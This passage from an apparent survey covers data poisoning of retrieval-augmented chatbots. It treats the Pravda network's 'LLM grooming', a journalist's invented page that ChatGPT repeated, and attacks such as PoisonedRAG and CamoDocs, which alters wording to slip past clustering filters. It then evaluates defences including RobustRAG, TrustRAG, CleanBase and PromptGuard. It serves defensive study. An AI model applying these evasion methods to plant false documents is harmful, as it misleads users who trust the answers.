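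The same report's count of links to Pravda articles is better evidence about retrieval. Only 56 answers linked to a Pravda article containing false claims, and some of those answers refuted the claim. About 151 answers repeated a false claim, so at least 95 of them had no such link. Two of the chatbots never cite sources, which explains some of the gap. However, the network only republishes material from other outlets, so a chatbot could have learned the same claims from those outlets or during training. The audit therefore shows that chatbots repeated claims published on Pravda sites, but for most of those answers it cannot show that a Pravda page was the cause.

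The main evidence for deliberate manipulation is the network's behaviour. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles a year, yet one of its English sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. Few people would pay for so many articles to reach so few readers, so the nonprofit concluded that the intended audience was probably AI models. It called the tactic "LLM grooming".

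The sites can also reach chatbots indirectly, through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors regularly cited Pravda sites. A chatbot that retrieves one of these articles may then repeat the claim and attribute it to Wikipedia, a far more trusted source.

### Manipulation or missing sources

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute the NewsGuard result. They criticise the company for not publishing all its prompts, for choosing obscure questions and for counting claims as repeated even when chatbots had flagged them as disinformation. The last objection seems only partly fair, because NewsGuard counted refutations separately, though it did count answers that repeated a claim with only a warning to be cautious as misinformation.

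In their own test, the researchers gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 on April 22, 2025. They ran each prompt four times per chatbot in Manchester and four times in Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers, or 8%, but only four of those used the links to support a falsehood. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or tied it to known disinformation, though about ten presented the Pravda pages as one side of "conflicting reports".

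The links followed a clear pattern. The number of answers for each type of prompt follows from the design.

| Type of prompt | Prompts | Answers | Answers linking to Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from NewsGuard's audit | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| Widely debunked claims | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Very specific claims from Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 |

Alyukov and colleagues attribute this pattern to data voids, topics on which few reliable sources exist. The search engine returns articles from respectable outlets if they have covered a claim, and Pravda's if nobody else has. On this view, a user will see Pravda material only after asking a narrow question about a poorly covered topic, and will believe it only if the chatbot's safeguards also fail. They add that exaggerating the network's influence helps its operators, who can use the attention to justify their budgets.

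The pattern shows that the network had a narrow reach in this test, but it does not rule out manipulation, because a publisher that deliberately floods search results would also do best where it has the least competition. The researchers set a demanding standard by expecting successful grooming to produce Pravda links across all types of prompt. They also acknowledge that someone can create a data void on purpose. Inventing an event creates such a void, because honest reporters have no reason to cover something that never happened.

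The chatbots also differed widely from these averages. Almost all the links came from Copilot, which gave only 104 of the 416 answers, so roughly three in ten of its answers must have linked to Pravda. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims, although it was not the chatbot citing Pravda. Blocking the network's sites would therefore have removed nearly all the links but left most of the false answers. Neither figure is a good estimate for chatbots today, because the test used 13 English prompts on a single day and the models' makers have since replaced them.

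### An invented hot dog contest

In 2026 a BBC reporter, Thomas Germain, created a data void and filled it. As he explained in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, a search specialist had told him that companies could change chatbots' answers just by publishing a page. On his little-visited personal website, he posted a ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, based on an invented contest in South Dakota, with himself in first place. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking as fact.

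The page worked without hidden instructions or optimised wording. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* noted that Google's data showed practically no searches for the topic, so a single page could easily dominate it. Germain had also invented a group of traffic police officers famous for hula-hooping. When his interviewer searched for them during the conversation, Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above the search results, described two of them.

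Such a void can close quickly. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival page claiming that she had won a later contest in Paris, but the chatbot still named Germain as champion. He suspects that other blog posts and his own BBC article had reinforced his page, even though the article explained that the contest was invented. If he is right, a correction can strengthen a false claim in a search engine that counts mentions without checking whether they support the claim.

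Beyond his own demonstration, Germain found the method in commercial use. Companies publish rankings of the best products in their field with their own product at the top, and chatbots repeat them. He found similar material behind answers on health and personal finance, including reviews of a medical product that relied on a fake study. These planted documents misled real customers, although the interview includes no figures on how many people saw the answers or acted on them.

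Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. On May 15, 2026, Google clarified that its existing spam policies also cover AI-generated answers in Search, according to PPC Land (2026). Google's policy now lists attempts to manipulate those answers as spam, and Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* reported that offending sites may face action. The change gives Google clearer grounds for removing manipulative pages, but Google still has to detect them first, which is harder.

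### What missing sources mean for a filter

The false sales report was easy to doubt because a genuine report contradicted it. A filter that looks for contradictions among the retrieved documents could have flagged the pair. On the hot dog question, it would have had nothing to flag until the BBC article and the rival's page gave other accounts. Until then, a majority vote among the documents would also have produced the false answer.

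A filter has to be able to pass on fewer documents than usual, or none, and the generator has to report when no reliable source was found. Suppose a chatbot retrieves five pages on an obscure question and the filter correctly rejects three. Replacing them with the next three in the ranking is unlikely to help, because the search has already used the most relevant pages. Alyukov and colleagues similarly suggest that search engines could attach a warning to questions that fall into a data void and pass it on to any chatbot using the results.

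A stricter rule would accept a claim only if two independent sources support it. That would have stopped Germain's page on the first day, but it would also reject a great deal of sound information, such as the lamp shop's current returns policy, which appears on only one page. The rule also depends on recognising independence, and 150 websites republishing the same article can look like 150 independent sources. A defender has to count a claim's original sources, which is much harder than counting the pages that repeat it.

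Blocking known bad publishers takes fewer resources, but NewsGuard itself considers it inadequate against the Pravda network, which keeps adding domains and repeats claims from outlets that would remain available. A company can instead accept documents only from sources it has approved or whose signatures it can check. The public web has no list of authorised writers for most subjects.

A defender can also fill a void in advance by publishing a reliable page. Alyukov and colleagues propose that search engines do this with the help of news organisations. It is often practical in a company's store, because staff can see which customer questions no document answers. It works less well against someone who invents an event, because nobody can correct a false claim before knowing what it is.

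## RobustRAG and TrustRAG: checking documents after retrieval

Attacks such as CorruptRAG work because the generator reads all the retrieved documents together, so a planted text can change how it interprets the genuine ones. A defender can prevent this by having the generator answer from one document at a time, so that a planted text affects only one answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, a defence based on this idea.

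### One answer per document

RobustRAG splits the k retrieved documents into groups, with one document each by default. The generator answers the question once per group and may reply "I don't know" if the group holds nothing relevant. For a multiple-choice question, the system counts the votes for each option. Free-text answers are harder to count, because "30 days" and "You have thirty days to send it back" are the same answer in different words. Xiang and colleagues offer two ways to combine such answers.

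The keyword method extracts the important words and phrases from each answer, counts each at most once per answer, and discards the rare ones. A planted document can therefore add only one to a word's count, however often it repeats the word. The generator then writes the final answer from the question and the remaining keywords, without any documents.

RobustRAG keeps a keyword only if it appears in at least min(α·n, β) answers, where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know". For short answers, the researchers set α to 0.2 and β to 3. If all ten documents yield an answer, a keyword must appear in at least two answers, so a single planted document cannot get an invented keyword through. Three planted documents that produce the same false keyword can always get it through, because the threshold never exceeds three. The generator then receives both the true and the false keyword.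 A higher threshold would block larger attacks but would also discard more genuine keywords.

For each next token, the probability method has the generator compute a separate list of probabilities from each document, then adds the lists together. Since a probability lies between 0 and 1, one planted document can add at most 1 to any token's total. If the highest total exceeds the second-highest by more than a set margin, the system writes the token with the highest total. Otherwise it writes the token that the generator would choose without any documents. This method requires access to the generator's probabilities, while the keyword method works with any model that returns text.

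### Ten documents and a vote

Suppose a furniture chain's branches repeat its returns policy on many pages. A customer asks how many days they have to return a chair, and the system chooses between 7, 30 and 60. Without an attack, the retriever returns ten documents. Read separately, seven give the current 30 days, one gives an outdated 60 days, and two give no answer. In order, the answers are 30, 30, 60, 30, none, 30, 30, none, 30 and 30.

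Each planted document that enters the top ten pushes out the lowest-ranked genuine one. The attacker does best by supporting the answer "60 days", because the outdated page already counts as a vote for it.

| Planted documents | Genuine votes for 30 days | Genuine votes for 60 days | Result if all planted documents say 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1 | 30 days wins, 7 to 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 30 days wins, 6 to 2 |
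| 2 | 5 | 1 | 30 days wins, 5 to 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 30 days wins, 5 to 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 60 days wins, 5 to 4 |

The correct answer still wins with three planted documents. In general, k′ planted documents cannot change the result if the winning answer leads by more than k′ votes among the k − k′ genuine documents. Four planted documents are enough to change the result in this example, although they are a minority of the ten, because irrelevant pages contribute no votes and the outdated page helps the attacker.

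This rule gives a certificate, a proof that up to k′ planted texts cannot change the answer, whatever their wording or rank. The certificate holds even against an attacker who knows the whole defence, whereas an attack success rate covers only attacks that have been tried. The proof takes more work for the keyword method. Software sorts the genuine keywords into those that always survive, those that never do, and those that the attacker could push over the threshold. It then runs the generator with every combination of the keywords that the attacker controls. A question counts as certified only if every resulting answer is correct.

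Computing the certificate requires the correct answer and an unpoisoned set of documents, so Xiang and colleagues compute it on test questions. An operator can learn what share of similar questions is safe, but not whether a particular customer's question is safe.

Voting cannot help when planted documents outnumber the useful ones. A PoisonedRAG attack with five texts can fill all five places in a prompt, leaving no genuine answer to count. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, the certified share fell to zero when five of the ten documents were planted.

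RobustRAG also fails when only one document contains the correct answer, as in the small lamp shop example. One page gives the current return period of 30 days, the 2023 page gives 60, and the other eight documents don't mention returns. The vote is tied before any attack, so one planted page giving 60 days creates a majority for the wrong answer. With only three answers to count, the keyword threshold falls below one and both numbers pass. The generator must then choose between "30 days" and "60 days", probably without the dates that showed which policy was current.

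### Accuracy lost and gained

Xiang and colleagues used Google Search to retrieve ten passages per question and certified their results against one planted passage. With Llama 2 7B as the generator, an ordinary system answered 57% of their Natural Questions sample correctly when there was no attack. RobustRAG answered 56% correctly with keywords and 53% with probabilities. Its answers were proven to stay correct despite one planted passage for 31% of the questions with keywords and 36% with probabilities, so many of its correct answers had no such guarantee.

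On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, Mistral 7B's accuracy without an attack rose from 69% to 71% with the keyword method and fell to 62% with the probability method. Putting three passages in each group removed that loss but weakened the certificate, since one planted passage then corrupted one of only four groups. Losses were larger for long answers. When another model graded Mistral's biographies out of 100, the score fell from 78.4 to between 63.4 and 71.2, depending on the version of RobustRAG.

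Against an actual PoisonedRAG text on RealtimeQA with Mistral, the defence cut the attack success rate from 80% to 15% with keywords and 11% with probabilities. Accuracy under attack rose from 16% to 72% and 56% respectively. These accuracies are much higher than the certified shares of 38% and 37%, because the certificate covers the worst possible text and PoisonedRAG does not adapt to the defence.

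Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a much larger drop in accuracy in *TrustRAG*, where they ran the keyword method with GPT-4o, usually with five retrieved documents. Without an attack, accuracy fell from 76% to 45% on Natural Questions and from 82% to 54% on HotpotQA. Five documents provide fewer votes than ten, and HotpotQA questions combine facts from several articles, which the generator reads separately. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones but leave this for future work.

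The teams also report different speeds: Xiang and colleagues measured 1.2 to 3.7 times the ordinary answering time, while Zhou and colleagues measured 11 to 12 times. The difference may depend on whether the separate answers are generated in parallel.

### Weighing the documents

An equal vote gives the shop's official policy and a stranger's page the same weight. According to *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026), ReliabilityRAG (Shen and colleagues, 2025) instead scores the retrieved evidence for reliability. *GuardRAG* groups it with RobustRAG and notes that such methods often require extra checks or more text processing. A reliability score could help the lamp shop if it favoured the 2026 policy. But the score must be based on something the attacker can't easily change, and Xiang and colleagues ignored rank and date because an attacker can manipulate both.

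*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares the retrieved documents before the generator reads any of them. A separate open model, called the surrogate encoder, processes the question alone and then the question with each document. The difference between the encoder's internal states with and without a document represents that document's effect. RAGSentinel subtracts the average effect, which mostly reflects the shared topic, and looks for documents that differ from the rest.

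To find the centre, it computes the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the others:

c = argminₓ Σ ‖x − zᵢ‖

where zᵢ represents document i after the subtraction. Outliers can drag an average a long way, but the geometric median stays near the main group as long as fewer than half the points are planted. RAGSentinel also checks how close each document is to its nearest neighbours. It keeps at most half of the documents, rounded up, and gives them to the generator in a single prompt. With ten documents, this takes eleven passes through the encoder and one call to the generator.

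Quan and colleagues prove that RAGSentinel's filter returns only genuine documents if fewer than half of the retrieved documents are planted, the genuine ones lie close together, and every planted document lies far enough from every genuine one. The proof no longer applies if an attacker writes a false text that the encoder represents much like a true one, and the researchers acknowledge that not every false document lies far enough from the genuine ones. RobustRAG's certificate requires no such condition on what the planted texts contain.

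They report low attack success rates even against attackers who know the procedure, but those attackers cannot query the chosen encoder or see its internal states. The lamp shop's problem also remains, because the page with the current policy is the outlier if most retrieved pages repeat the old one.

### TrustRAG: removing texts that are too alike

RobustRAG and RAGSentinel both rely on most of the retrieved texts being genuine, but PoisonedRAG can make genuine texts the minority by planting five of its own. Zhou and colleagues' TrustRAG instead treats the closeness of those five texts' embeddings as a sign that they may be planted.

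In its first stage, TrustRAG divides the retrieved documents into two clusters with K-means, which assigns each document to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its documents, and repeats. TrustRAG then looks for a suspiciously tight cluster, using a cosine similarity threshold of 0.85. It also measures shared wording with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest series of words that two texts contain in the same order. If the wording overlaps too little, TrustRAG keeps the cluster so that one planted text does not cause the removal of the genuine texts grouped with it.

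This stage finds groups of planted texts well but mostly misses a single one. Zhou and colleagues report its F1 score, which is high only if a filter catches most planted documents and flags few harmless ones. On Natural Questions, with one of the three embedding models they tried, the score was between 85% and 98% for two to five planted texts, but only 3% for one. When there were no planted texts, the stage still removed 15% of the genuine documents on Natural Questions and 29% on MS-MARCO.

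In the second stage, the generator first writes up to 50 words about the question from memory, or says it doesn't know. It then compares this note with the remaining documents and is told to leave out any that are irrelevant, conflict with the rest or dictate an answer. Finally, it weighs the result against its own knowledge and answers. The full procedure takes slightly more than twice as long as usual.

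The table shows results for PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, with Llama 3.1 8B as the generator and five retrieved documents.

| Planted texts | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, first stage only | Attack success, both stages | Accuracy, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 9% | 82% |
| 2 | 93% | 2% | 1% | 83% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 1% | 84% |
| 4 | 98% | 19% | 1% | 85% |
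| 5 | 98% | 6% | 2% | 83% |

The second stage provides nearly all the protection against a single planted text. With GPT-4o, the full system held the success rate of such attacks to 4–8% on the three question collections.

TrustRAG's accuracy barely changes even with enough planted texts to fill the prompt. Many of the correct answers must come from the model's memory, since Llama 3.1 8B alone answers 70% of these questions. Memory may not explain everything, because TrustRAG reached 67% on HotpotQA with five planted texts, compared with 38% for the model alone. But a test on old public questions cannot show how TrustRAG works on facts the model has never seen.

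### When the model does not know the answer

*CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested TrustRAG on such facts using NeoQA, a set of questions about invented events. NeoQA's makers release it in encrypted form to keep it out of training data. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B with no attack.

| | NeoQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without documents | 3.3% | 37.2% |
| Accuracy with ordinary retrieval | 29.1% | 49.1% |
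| Accuracy with TrustRAG | 5.8% | 43.7% |
| Retrieved documents that TrustRAG removed | 91.5% | 12.8% |

On NeoQA, TrustRAG removed nearly all the evidence, and the model did little better than with no document store. Most of this damage doesn't show up on HotpotQA because the model can answer many of those questions from memory. Jung and colleagues tried thresholds for the similarity check from 0.10 to 0.99, but accuracy on NeoQA never exceeded 12.6%. NeoQA's questions are difficult even with all the documents, so the size of the loss may differ elsewhere. Still, a store of private facts is closer to NeoQA than to HotpotQA.

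TRIS, the filter by Munir and colleagues, is more cautious when the language model lacks the relevant knowledge. It first embeds the documents with a second model, sorts them into three clusters and keeps the largest. It then runs the check for copied questions described earlier. In an optional third step, a language model answers from memory and compares each document with its answer. This step drops a document only if the document strongly contradicts that answer and shows no sign of being a legitimate update. If the model is unsure, TRIS keeps the document.

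A model that knows nothing about the lamp shop would therefore keep both the current policy and the planted page. The exception for updates could also let through CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG texts, which are designed to resemble updates.

Munir and colleagues retrieved 50 documents per question and planted five, so planted documents made up at most a tenth of the prompt. The first two steps reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. When the attacker reworded the copied question and varied the false passages, the success rate on Natural Questions was 32%, or 15% with the language model check. Even with the filter, accuracy on HotpotQA under attack remained 16 points below its level without an attack.

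In the same experiments, TrustRAG allowed 2%, 11% and 20% of the attacks on the three collections. Munir and colleagues had switched off the step that compares retrieved documents with the model's own knowledge. They also describe TrustRAG as a single learned trust score, although Zhou and colleagues designed it to need no training, so they may have tested a different method.

### How reliably planted texts form groups

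The first stage of TrustRAG depends on planted texts lying close together. Jiao and colleagues checked this in 900 cases, from three attacks on three question collections. The planted texts were closer to each other than to the genuine ones in 896 cases, and a clustering method put all the retrieved planted texts into one group in 862.

Their filter, GuardRAG, uses this pattern without calling a language model. It retrieves ten documents instead of five, removes near-copies, and repeatedly merges the closest documents into groups. The distance limit at which merging stops depends on the question. GuardRAG sorts the documents' distances to their nearest neighbours and sets the limit at the middle of the largest jump. If the distances were 0.20, 0.22, 0.25, 0.60 and 0.65, the largest jump would be from 0.25 to 0.60 and the limit would be 0.425. If the limit is too high, GuardRAG skips the grouping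 to avoid removing genuine evidence.

GuardRAG then scores every group of at least three documents, giving higher scores to groups that are larger, tighter and more similar to the question. It removes the highest-scoring group and passes the other documents to the generator.

The main test covered three attacks, presumably the same three as in the measurement: black-box PoisonedRAG, white-box PoisonedRAG and PoisonCraft. Each attack used five planted texts per question. Averaged over six generators, success rates across the collections ranged from 0.8% to 8.0% for black-box PoisonedRAG, 5.7% to 16.2% for the white-box version, and 2.2% to 4.5% for PoisonCraft. GuardRAG wrongly removed between 0% and 10% of the genuine documents.

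The 896 cases therefore provide no evidence about attacks that need only one document. GuardRAG cannot target such a document because it forms no group, and it would also leave two matching texts in place. It removes only one group per question, so a second group of planted texts could also survive.

TrustRAG may also mistake honest repetition for an attack. The furniture chain's branch pages all state the same policy in similar words, so they could form a large, tight group that closely matches the question. Removing near-copies first reduces this risk, but a page that words the policy slightly differently could still look like part of an attack. TrustRAG may therefore remove the same pages that would give the correct answer its votes under RobustRAG.

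### CamoDocs: planted texts that do not cluster

CamoDocs, an attack that Jung and colleagues published in August 2026, is designed to avoid this pattern. Each planted document combines a harmless passage on the subject with a passage supporting the false answer, and the attack changes some words in the harmless passage to move the documents' embeddings further apart. The documents do not contain the target question, so a filter that looks for copied questions won't catch them either.

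The researchers planted ten documents per question and tested seven defences. The table shows the results for four of them on HotpotQA, with Llama 3.1 8B as the generator.

| Defence | PoisonedRAG | CamoDocs | CamoDocs with the question added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a copied question | 7.6% | 75.2% | 7.8% |
| Language model as filter | 60.0% | 71.2% | 72.6% |
| RobustRAG | 52.9% | 53.1% | 57.6% |
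| TrustRAG | 8.2% | 29.1% | 10.4% |

RobustRAG did badly against both PoisonedRAG and CamoDocs because ten planted documents per question could outnumber the genuine ones in the prompt. TrustRAG stopped most CamoDocs attacks, but more than three times as many got through as with PoisonedRAG. Adding the question to the planted documents made them easy to catch again.

Against TrustRAG, the false passages alone succeeded on 8.7% of the questions, and combining them with pieces of harmless text raised the success rate only to 11.5%. Changing the words to spread out the embeddings raised it to 28.7%. A last step that made the wording more natural added less than half a percentage point.

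Those altered words may give a defender another way to find the documents. Even after that last step, the documents' average perplexity under GPT-2 was about 401, far above the roughly 70 that Chang and colleagues measured for PoisonedRAG texts. None of the seven defences checks perplexity. A perplexity check that failed against fluent PoisonedRAG texts might work better here, though the two figures come from different experiments.

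CamoDocs was also less successful on the other collections. With the same generator, its average success across the seven defences was 61% on HotpotQA, 32% on Natural Questions and 25% on MS-MARCO. PoisonedRAG averaged 42% on Natural Questions and 43% on MS-MARCO. A text that doesn't contain the question is probably harder to get into the prompt.

Newer generators did not solve the problem. On HotpotQA, CamoDocs averaged a 62% success rate against GPT-5.4-mini and 55% against Claude Haiku 4.5, both small commercial models. With TrustRAG in place, the rates were 24% and 8%. Haiku's rates may be lower because it knew more of the answers or relied more on its own knowledge, but the test does not separate these explanations.

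### Looking at attention inside the generator

Another method examines how the generator uses the documents. As a language model writes each token, it gives every earlier token a weight, called attention, that affects how much that token contributes to the next one. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, add up these weights for each document and divide by the document's length. Their detector, D-SCAN, then measures how evenly the attention is spread, using entropy:

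H = −Σ wᵢ log wᵢ

where wᵢ is document i's share of the total. Five documents with equal shares give an entropy of 1.61. If one document has 80% and the other four have 5% each, the entropy falls to 0.78. In the experiments, planted texts tended to draw attention away from the genuine ones and lower the entropy.

D-SCAN feeds this and similar measurements into a simple classifier, which Ren and colleagues trained on prompts with and without planted texts. They report AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one; guessing would give 0.5. Across three question collections, the AUC was 0.80 to 0.88 when the generator wrote one answer and 0.83 to 0.93 when it wrote ten. The detector also flagged many attacks that had failed to change the answer.

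This method requires the generator's attention weights, so it suits open-weight models that a company runs itself, not commercial services that return only text. The test used only PoisonedRAG texts, which made up two of the five documents, so it does not show whether CamoDocs or a single-document attack would produce the same attention pattern. Attention could also concentrate on one page in an untampered store, for instance when only the lamp shop's 2026 policy answers the question.

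## CleanBase: searching the whole store for groups of similar documents

TrustRAG and GuardRAG compare only the few documents retrieved for one question, so they repeat the comparison for every question. In *CleanBase*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) search the whole store for groups of planted texts before anyone asks a question. The defender needs only the documents and an embedding model, which can differ from the retriever's. After the defender deletes the flagged documents, the system runs as before, with no added delay for users.

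Like TrustRAG's first stage, the method relies on the closeness of the texts that PoisonedRAG plants for one question.

### From links to groups

CleanBase first embeds every document and links it to its ten nearest neighbours, measured by cosine similarity. Two documents are linked if either is among the other's ten nearest neighbours.

Next, it removes the weaker links. It takes a random half of the links, computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of their similarities, and keeps only links with a similarity above

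τ = μ + 2.5σ

Finally, it flags every clique, meaning a group of at least three documents in which each one has a link to all the others.

Suppose an attacker plants three pages, A1, A2 and A3, in the lamp shop's store, and all three give customers 7 days to return a lamp. B is the 2023 return policy, C is the current one, and D explains how to clean a lampshade. In this invented example, the links across the whole store have a mean similarity of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.08, so the threshold is 0.62 + 2.5 × 0.08 = 0.82.

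| Pair | Similarity | Link after the second step |
|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | 0.94 | yes |
| A1 and A3 | 0.91 | yes |
| A2 and A3 | 0.89 | yes |
| B and C | 0.87 | yes |
| A1 and C | 0.79 | no |
| All other pairs | below 0.79 | no |

```
  A1 ----- A2        B ----- C
    \     /
     \   /
      A3             D
```

CleanBase flags A1, A2 and A3. B and C are similar enough to keep their link, but no third document is grouped with them, so CleanBase keeps both. The outdated policy therefore stays in the store along with the current one.

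CleanBase needs the threshold because every document has ten nearest neighbours, even if it barely resembles them. When Jin and colleagues removed the threshold, CleanBase flagged 99.5% of the harmless documents in the Natural Questions store.

### Results on six stores

The researchers tested nine attacks on six stores, ranging from 5,183 scientific documents (SciFact) to more than 5.4 million Wikipedia documents (FEVER). Five of the attacks put explicit commands in the documents. The other four were the two versions of PoisonedRAG; GASLITEing, which optimises texts to rank high for many questions; and Phantom, whose texts are retrieved when a question contains a trigger word.

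CleanBase's average false positive rate was below 2% for every attack. On average, it missed at most 2% of the documents with explicit commands and none of the GASLITEing texts. It missed 5.7% of the texts from black-box PoisonedRAG, 16.5% from Phantom and 34.2% from white-box PoisonedRAG.

CleanBase's results on white-box planted texts varied widely between stores. It missed 0.2% of them on ArguAna, a collection of arguments, but 66.0% on FEVER and 72.6% on Natural Questions. White-box PoisonedRAG adjusts each text separately to match the question, which makes the texts less alike. Zou and colleagues had found that access to the retriever hardly improved the attack, but here it helped the planted texts escape detection, even though they weren't designed to.

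Removing the flagged documents reduced the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG on HotpotQA from 97% to 6%. Some of the remaining successes did not come from planted documents. In the simplest command attack, no planted document reached the generator after the clean-up, but 6.3% of answers on average still counted as successes. The black-box average of 8.3% across the six stores is therefore close to the lowest rate this test could show. White-box PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions still succeeded 73% of the time, down from 91%.

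How many planted texts CleanBase misses depends heavily on the embedding model. The main test used a version of Contriever trained on MS-MARCO, both in the retriever and in CleanBase, and CleanBase missed 9.6% of the black-box texts on Natural Questions. It missed 41.6% with the original Contriever and 92.6% with ANCE. But on FiQA, a store of financial texts, it missed none with the original Contriever. A defender would need to plant test documents in their own store to find out which model works there.

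### PromptGuard and DataSentinel as document screens

A defender can also check each document separately for commands, for example with PromptGuard, a classifier that Meta released in 2024. According to its model card, *Prompt-Guard-86M*, it labels each text as harmless, as an "injection" (out-of-place commands addressed to a language model), or as a "jailbreak" (an explicit attempt to override a model's instructions). It reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so a defender has to split longer documents.

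*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) builds on an older detection method that tells a language model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the text contains a command, the model may follow it and fail to repeat the key, which reveals the command. Liu and colleagues made this test more sensitive by training the model to be especially likely to follow such commands. They alternated between optimising attacks to evade the detector and retraining the detector on those attacks. In their own tests, the false positive rate was close to zero and the false negative rate on existing attacks was at most 7%.

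Jin and colleagues compared both screens with CleanBase. The table shows averages over the six stores for the Combined Attack, which uses explicit commands, and for four attacks that target document stores.

| | PromptGuard | DataSentinel | CleanBase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless documents flagged | 27.9% | 0.4% | 1.6–1.9% |
| Missed: Combined Attack | 0.0% | 19.0% | 0.0% |
| Missed: PoisonedRAG, black-box | 35.6% | 98.4% | 5.7% |
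| Missed: PoisonedRAG, white-box | 44.8% | 97.2% | 34.2% |
| Missed: Phantom | 29.4% | 99.2% | 16.5% |
| Missed: GASLITEing | 3.8% | 52.0% | 0.0% |

DataSentinel missed nearly all the PoisonedRAG texts because they contain a false answer but no command that would stop the model from repeating the key. Liu and colleagues had warned that their detector works less well when the attacker wants the model to do the same task but produce a different result, such as a false answer to the same question. DataSentinel is also slow. It took 614 minutes to check the 57,638 documents in FiQA, while PromptGuard took 13 minutes and CleanBase took one. At DataSentinel's speed, checking the Natural Questions store would take about 20 days.

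PromptGuard seems to catch more PoisonedRAG texts, but it flags over a quarter of the harmless documents, and 57.5% of those in HotpotQA. Meta recommends the unmodified classifier for high-risk uses that can tolerate some false positives, and advises developers to train it further on their own data. Jin and colleagues used it unmodified and counted both warning labels as malicious. Meta's *Prompt Guard* describes a later version that has no separate injection label, so these error rates may not apply to that version.

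### Cleaning the store or filtering each question

TrustRAG and CleanBase both reduced the average success rate over all nine attacks to about 9%, but their strengths differ. The first three columns of this table show attack success rates, and the fourth shows how often the retriever found at least one document with the answer to an ordinary question.

| | Black-box PoisonedRAG | White-box PoisonedRAG | Phantom | Answer document found | Time per question |
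|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 52.7% | 58.3% | 40.2% | 66.0% | 8.4 s |
| TrustRAG | 10.2% | 10.7% | 10.8% | 55.4% | 19.9 s |
| CleanBase | 8.3% | 29.5% | 11.5% | 65.7% | no added time |

TrustRAG defends much better than CleanBase against white-box PoisonedRAG, probably because its second stage compares the documents with the generator's internal knowledge. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 1% of the time with TrustRAG and 73% with CleanBase. But TrustRAG also discards relevant genuine documents and slows every answer. The researchers tested ReliabilityRAG against only one attack because their own implementation of it took 162.9 seconds per question.

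### About one correct flag in a hundred

CleanBase had a false positive rate of 1.8% on Natural Questions, so it flagged about 48,000 of the 2.68 million harmless documents. It also flagged about 450 of the 500 texts from black-box PoisonedRAG, so only about 1% of its flags were correct. At one minute per document, a person would need about 800 hours to check everything it flagged.

The proportion of correct flags depends on how many documents the attacker plants. An attacker targeting a single question would plant five documents, and fewer than one flag in 10,000 would be correct. On SciFact, CleanBase caught all 500 planted documents and flagged only about five harmless ones, so 99% of the flags were correct. But planted documents made up almost 9% of that store, a share few real stores would reach.

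This calculation is possible only because Jin and colleagues report how many harmless documents CleanBase flags at the threshold it uses. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) examined 21 published evaluations of defences against planted documents and found that 12 reported no such figure.

### Are the lost documents redundant?

Jin and colleagues reply that losing 48,000 harmless documents has little effect, because other documents in the store contain the same knowledge. They asked up to 500 ordinary questions per store, and the retriever found a document containing the answer almost as often as before. Few of those questions could have depended on the 1.8% of documents that CleanBase removed, so they also sampled up to 500 harmless documents that at least one of the three detectors had flagged, had GPT-4o-mini write a question about each, and checked whether the system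 could still answer it.

The second test is less demanding than it seems. Most of the sampled documents were PromptGuard's mistakes, since it flags far more than the other two. On Natural Questions, the retriever found the source document for 94.4% of the questions before CleanBase's clean-up and 92.6% afterwards. Each question has one source document, so the drop is a net loss of about nine of the 500 questions. That is too few to change the average answer score much, and it stayed at 83.7. The drop was larger in smaller stores, from 95.2% to 80.8% on ArguAna and from 100% to 78.3% on SciFact.

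The answer score can also be high for a wrong answer. It measures how similar an answer's embedding is to that of a reference answer, and "You have 60 days to return a lamp" is very similar to the same sentence with 30 days. After PromptGuard's clean-up, the retriever found the source document for only 1.4% of the Natural Questions sample, yet the answer score fell by 10 points. Other documents may have supplied some of the answers, but a score that falls so little when nearly every source is lost is weak evidence of redundancy.

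A deeper problem with the reply is that CleanBase removes documents because they resemble one another, as redundant documents do. It deletes the whole group without keeping one copy. If the lamp shop had also kept its 2020 policy, worded like the other two, the three policies would form a clique and the shop would lose the current one. The same could happen to leaflets that give the dose of a medicine for three age groups. Keeping one document from each group would avoid some of these losses, but it would also leave one planted document from each group in the store.

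A defender could instead hold flagged documents for staff to check. This is realistic for a store of a few thousand pages.

### What the error bounds guarantee

Jin and colleagues also derive upper bounds on both error rates. Let p be the probability of a stray link, meaning that two documents pass the threshold although nobody planted both for the same question. The bound on the false positive rate is

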